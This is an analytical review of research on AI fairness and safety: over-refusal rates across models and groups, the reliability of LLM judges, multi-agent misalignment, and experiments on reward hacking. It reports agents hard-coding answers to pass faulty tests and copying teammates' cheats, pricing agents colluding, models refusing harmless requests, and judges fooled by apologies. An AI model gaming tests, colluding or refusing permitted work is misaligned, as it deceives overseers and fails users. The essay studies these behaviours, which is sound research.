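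This explanation is reasonable, but the audit didn't test the proposed solution of training a model on separate datasets for separate harms. The closest evidence comes from BeaverTails, another preference dataset, whose annotators checked each answer against 14 named categories of harm. About 45% of its preferred answers were still harmful, nearly the same as in Anthropic's dataset, so naming the harms evidently doesn't guarantee that annotators have good answers to choose from. A developer with a separate solution for each harm would also have to fit them all into one model and decide what happens when they conflict.

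The conclusion is also in slight tension with the idea of cascading disparity. If disparities in privacy, accuracy and safety share a root cause, as Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh argue, fixing that cause should help with all of them. The two views are compatible if better representation is only a first step and each harm then needs separate work, but neither paper discusses how to reconcile them.

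### The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

Chehbouni and her co-authors conclude that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness partly reflects poor data and crude objectives. Developers often say that a safer model must be less helpful. Of 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's dataset, half mention such a trade-off or "alignment tax", often treating it as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and her co-authors accept that the two aims can conflict, as when someone asks for instructions on how to kill a person. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group makes nobody safer. They write that "a good system is one that functions appropriately for everyone", and they blame the habit of leaving ethical questions to the last stage of development.

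Their experiment can't settle this, because the full dataset raised refusals of safe and unsafe prompts together, as both explanations would predict. Al Hasan and Biswas provide better evidence. They tested 21 models with public weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. On one test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

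However, comparing models can hide a trade-off within each one. A good smoke detector has fewer false alarms than a bad one and misses fewer fires, but turning up the sensitivity on either produces more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 may show a similar trade-off. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So the word "partly" in the audit's conclusion seems right. Better data and models shrink the trade-off, but some of it probably remains.

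The audit criticizes learning from human feedback (LHF) for treating safety as a mathematical problem and for flattening differences between communities' values. It does not reject alignment, however, and says that "advancing technical solutions for safety through LHF remains critical".

### Exaggerated safety in newer models

Refusals of harmless requests have become much rarer in the Llama family since Chehbouni's first study. These are the rates that Al Hasan and Biswas measured on four tests:

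| Model | BOLD | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.87% | 10.38% | 6.62% | 9.78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.80% | 11.12% | 17.08% | 4.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53% | 3.67% | 8.61% | 3.78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01% | 0.26% | 1.99% | 0.67% |

The decline isn't steady, and the last model is much larger as well as newer. But size alone doesn't make a model overcautious, since the largest model here refuses least, while the largest Llama 2 model in the 2024 study refused most.

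Averages can still hide differences between groups. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with its average of 8.61%. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the answer might seem discriminatory.

The same groups may get more protection when a request really is harmful. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write hostile material about 41 groups, changing only the name of the group. Among religious groups, all three refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims. Refusals were also high for Mexicans, while Americans, Canadians and French people got the least protection of any nationality. Gemini and Llama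 also protected transgender people more than men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Extra caution around certain words could plausibly produce both effects. Members of these groups would then be safer from abuse but worse served when they talk about themselves, and a fix that only made a model less sensitive to those words could remove the protection.

Other groups may also get less protection. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. DeepSeek-R1-7B was an exception to the pattern and did worst on prompts about Jewish people.

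In models that process images, the differences aren't simply between majority and minority groups. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about a pictured person. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people, 36.6% for white people and 35.4% for black people. Many of its refusals said that one shouldn't judge by appearance. This is sometimes a good answer, but that doesn't justify giving it more often for Asian people. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused no more than 2.2% of the time for any group.

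All these models are well behind the best of late 2026. For newer models, the evidence comes mostly from developers. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and in July it reported that Claude Opus 5's rate was among the lowest of any recent model. The summaries of these results don't break them down by group, so they don't show whether the remaining refusals affect some groups more than others.

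Some current models do refuse a lot of harmless work, but for a different reason. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and accepts that they will also block some benign ones. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark, with science questions flagged as biology or cybersecurity and passed to an older model. This presumably disadvantages scientists and security researchers, whatever their ethnic group.

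### Language models as judges

Most of the newer results depend on a language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal, a safe reply or a harmful one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Farnadi co-wrote, argues that researchers adopted such judges too quickly. It borrows two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it claims to. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is reliable but not valid.

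They question four assumptions: that a language model can stand in for human judgement, that it is a capable evaluator, that machine judging can safely be scaled up, and that it is cheap. Researchers usually validate a model as a stand-in by showing that its scores correlate with people's. This is weak evidence if the people had vague instructions or disagreed among themselves, as the readers in the group's own audit did. In contested tasks such as detecting hate speech, machine judges also tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide important disagreements.

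Safety testing is one of their main examples. They cite experiments in which small wording changes led safety judges to pass up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless, and others in which adding an apology was enough to mislead a judge. If judges rate polite answers as safe, developers who use those ratings in training will get models that are polite but not necessarily safe. The toxicity classifier in the Llama 2 study had already failed this way when it passed every harmful refusal.

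The problem is smaller for exaggerated safety. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, whose measurements of refusals correlated at 0.99. For harmful answers the correlation was 0.36, and one judge's rate for Llama-3.1-8B was ten times the other's (1.12% against 0.11%). The figures on who gets refused are therefore fairly solid, at least in terms of reliability. The figures on who gets protected depend a good deal on the judge, and so does the finding that the two kinds of error are uncorrelated.

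Chehbouni and colleagues want the field to stop relying on companies to evaluate the products they sell, and to set up mechanisms for transparent evaluation instead. They don't want to abolish machine judges, which could spare people from reading traumatic material.

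## Alignment among many AI agents, and catastrophic risk

The audit that criticized harmlessness as a training target examined one model answering one person, but developers now often have several AI agents work together, sometimes for users who want different things. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent separately isn't enough when agents act and interact in a shared environment. Farnadi is the last of its four authors. It is a position paper with no experiments, but it is closer to the usual concerns of AI safety than her group's work on disparities or refusals.

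Part of the difficulty is the word "alignment". Researchers who build multi-agent systems use it for agents whose goals fit together, while AI safety researchers use it for systems that act on human intentions and values. Carichon and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- **Objective alignment:** the agents' goals fit together well enough for them to complete the task.
- **Human value alignment:** the agents respect fundamental human values.
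- **Preferential alignment:** each agent follows its own user's understanding of those values, and the intentions and preferences that result.

They call the combination holistic alignment. An agent is holistically aligned if its objectives fit with those of the other agents, it doesn't compromise the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and it ensures humanity's well-being. The last condition is too strict if taken literally, since nobody could show that a scheduling assistant ensures humanity's well-being. It probably makes more sense as a ban on serious harm.

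### The earthquake example

After an earthquake, a humanitarian NGO, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm use AI agents to arrange medical aid. The agents negotiate airspace, routes and supplies under time pressure. The parties share the objective of delivering aid effectively, but the NGO prefers to distribute it by need, each government to put its own citizens first, and the firm to keep costs down and fulfil its contracts. Human values require the agents to protect life, work openly, respect international law and avoid bias in who gets help.

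Carichon and colleagues describe the conflict without numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there are 100 medical kits, and 30 people in one government's territory and 70 people across the border each need one. The NGO's agent proposes sending 30 kits to the government's territory and 70 across the border. The government's agent proposes the reverse, and they settle on 50 each. Every kit arrives, and each agent has won something for its user. But the government's territory has 20 more kits than it needs, and 20 people across the border go without.

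When no solution suits everyone, Carichon and colleagues suggest considering Pareto-optimal solutions, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This rules out little in the invented case, because every split from 30–70 to 70–30 is Pareto-optimal for the two negotiators. Any change that brings one closer to its preferred split takes the other further away. They also call for well-defined metrics to choose among these trade-offs. Choosing the metric is the hard part, because it means deciding whose preferences count and how much.

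Fairness researchers have argued for years about whose preferences AI systems prioritize, and Carichon and colleagues bring that debate into alignment research. They call for research on how gender, race, class and geopolitical influence affect those priorities. Models trained mostly on North American data may marginalize other values when agents collaborate, which extends a complaint Farnadi made in 2023. Carichon and colleagues also worry that inequality among agents will lead to inequality among their users. For example, a tenant with a free assistant might negotiate the rent against a landlord with a much better one.

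Combining preferences is hard even when all the agents are equally capable. Suppose three agents must decide which of three towns to help first. The first ranks them north, east, south; the second east, south, north; and the third south, north, east. A majority prefers north to east, a majority prefers east to south, and a majority prefers south to north, so majority voting gives no answer. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes this problem. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once, including that no single voter dictates the result. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, infer that no debate between agents can guarantee a fair outcome. That goes a little too far, since the theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and aid agents could also compare how badly each town needs help.

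Their experiment is more encouraging than the theorem. Two agents debated for three rounds over how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, and the other either had no such guidance or favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. Neither agent's allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. The ethical agent only partly moderated the biased one. Still, the result helps balance a paper that mostly discusses how interaction makes things worse.

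### Mechanisms borrowed from human groups

Carichon and colleagues base most of their account of how agents might go wrong on research on people. Members of a group tend to rely on whoever seems most confident, and they check facts less when they trust a leader. Under groupthink, a group adopts one member's values and may choose something that most members didn't want. Shared decisions also make it hard to work out who was responsible. If the government's agent in the earthquake example ran on the most capable model, the other agents might defer to it and adopt a plan that favors that government's citizens. Carichon and colleagues think rewarding agents for collaboration could make such conformity common.

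Some of their evidence comes from research outside AI. They cite a review of research on condom use for the claim that influential members steer negotiations, and a study of children's discussions for how strong views spread through a group. Their evidence on collusion is more direct. In a 2024 experiment, Fish and colleagues showed that pricing agents built on language models could together keep prices above competitive levels, at customers' expense.

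According to an appendix, findings about people may not transfer to AI agents and are hypotheses to test. This reflects what the argument has established more accurately than the main text, which refers to "the inevitability of new risks".

The remedies come from the same literature. Carichon and colleagues suggest sharing information widely, giving each agent's view equal weight, bringing in outside judges, letting agents build reputations, and narrowing the gap between winners' and losers' rewards. They end with three recommendations for the field:

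1. Study alignment with people and alignment among agents as a single problem.
2. Develop metrics and evaluations for misalignment in groups of agents.
3. Create frameworks and regulations that make it possible to trace responsibility, with penalties for breaking the rules.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Vaid (2026) has since tested one of these mechanisms on AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. For example, the test for a program that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent can respond honestly by submitting correct code that fails the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It cheats if it adds a special rule that returns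 5 for that input, which its instructions forbid.

In many of the experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any marks.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
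|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Team record contained a cheat marked accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The results support the paper's claim that individual alignment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. A developer who tested this model alone would have found it fairly honest, and would have badly misjudged how it behaves alongside an agent whose cheating is accepted. The results also support a narrow version of the claims about conformity and one bad member corrupting a group.

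Two other findings count against a purely social explanation. In the first round, when the team record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. Copying may also be partly practical, because every correct solution failed and a teammate's cheat gave the agent code that passed. Vaid thinks agents treat the acceptance mark as permission, and changing only the mark did change how many copied. But in one experiment, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

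The paper's account of group behaviour also needs some correction in light of Vaid's experiments. In most of them, the agents were copies of one model and differed only in what they had seen, whereas Carichon and colleagues write that individuals must differ in personality, values or cognitive capacity for misalignment to emerge from social dynamics. Persuasion also mattered less than one would expect from the paper. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it didn't.

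The proposed remedies had mixed success. The outside AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Sharing information both spread the cheat and helped stop it. Warnings need to come early. After an honest agent posted one in the chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unmarked, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it.

The effect may also be short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

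Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. His agents had no users with competing interests, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether a powerful agent would dominate, whose values would prevail, or whether inequality between users would grow. They also didn't test the earthquake example.

### Is alignment really a social process?

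In Vaid's results, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests an objection. If one model can resist, the spread of cheating looks like a defect in the models that can't, and the remedy is to train them better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers some support. It describes agents that learned exploits from other agents on a message board, and suggests they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

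The objection is also practical. Testing twenty kinds of agent is manageable, but they can form 15,504 different groups of five, and nobody will test them all. A company could also use talk of a social process to blame the group for what its own product did.

This is a good objection to contagion, but one model's record on one kind of task is weak evidence for it. Vaid notes that in a different experiment by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Developers also can't tell which models will resist unless they test them with other models. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when the record contained no accepted cheat (9% against 17%), but more often when it contained one (86% against 58%).

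The objection is much weaker against the earthquake example, where the result can be unjust even if each agent serves its user faithfully. Better training would help only if it taught agents when to refuse their users, and developers would then have to decide whose values justify a refusal. So the case for treating alignment as a social problem is stronger where users' interests conflict than where agents copy bad habits, although the experiments so far are mostly about copying.

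### What the paper claims about catastrophe

In their review of alignment research, Carichon and colleagues list power-seeking among the documented concerns, along with self-preservation incentives, which may become uncontrollable as agents approach superintelligence. They cite Bostrom's 2014 book and a 2025 paper by Bengio and others for this. They also cite the philosopher Leonard Dung for the view that misaligned AI may threaten humanity's existence even without malicious intent. The same paragraph of the review begins with AI that amplifies social bias, so it lists discrimination and existential risk together as possible effects of misaligned AI.

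They also give warnings of their own. They want researchers to act before multi-agent systems become too complex and the consequences "may be irreversible for humanity's well-being". They write that unequal power among competing agents, if uncontrolled, "could lead to catastrophic misalignment", especially since language models tend to flatter. In their conclusion, they add that superintelligent systems without aligned goals and proper constraints "may rationally choose to cooperate at the expense of human interests", and might cooperate more effectively than humans can.

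These warnings are conditional, and the paper gives no probability, date or detailed scenario for any of them. Its passage on power-seeking is mostly about people who defer to confident leaders, rather than the usual AI safety worry about systems that accumulate resources. Vaid's results don't address that worry, because an agent that cheats on a faulty test isn't seeking power.

The paper covers systems that endanger everyone equally, a danger that the cascading-disparity framework left out. Such a system does not meet the definition of holistic alignment, which includes humanity's well-being as well as balance between users.

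### Farnadi's signatures and workshops

Farnadi wrote these warnings with three co-authors, and the paper doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. A search found no statements on catastrophic risk by her alone, and no title on her own list of interviews and videos mentions the subject.

Farnadi is not among the several hundred signatories displayed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bengio and Valérie Pisano, who is listed as Mila's chief executive, both signed it. Bengio also signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months, but it is unclear whether Farnadi did.

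Two Canadian letters concerned the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which aimed to address "risks of harm and biased output". In April 2023, Mila circulated a letter urging Parliament to support the bill. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, names Bengio and several executives among the 78 signatories, but doesn't say whether Farnadi signed. A year later, 24 organizations and 34 individuals, not including Farnadi, signed the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), which asked the government to withdraw the bill and consult the public. People don't sign open letters for many reasons, so these letters aren't evidence of her view on catastrophic risk.

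Her interest in alignment is easier to document. In April 2026 she and seven others organized *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). She also co-wrote one of the workshop's papers with Carichon, Arzaghi and three others. The previous workshop in the series, NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, was about how to define and measure fairness. The call for papers that Dieng (2026) posted as *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop* listed the normative foundations of alignment, cultural differences, the oversight of AI agents, and "long-term fairness and societal impact" as topics, but not catastrophic risk.
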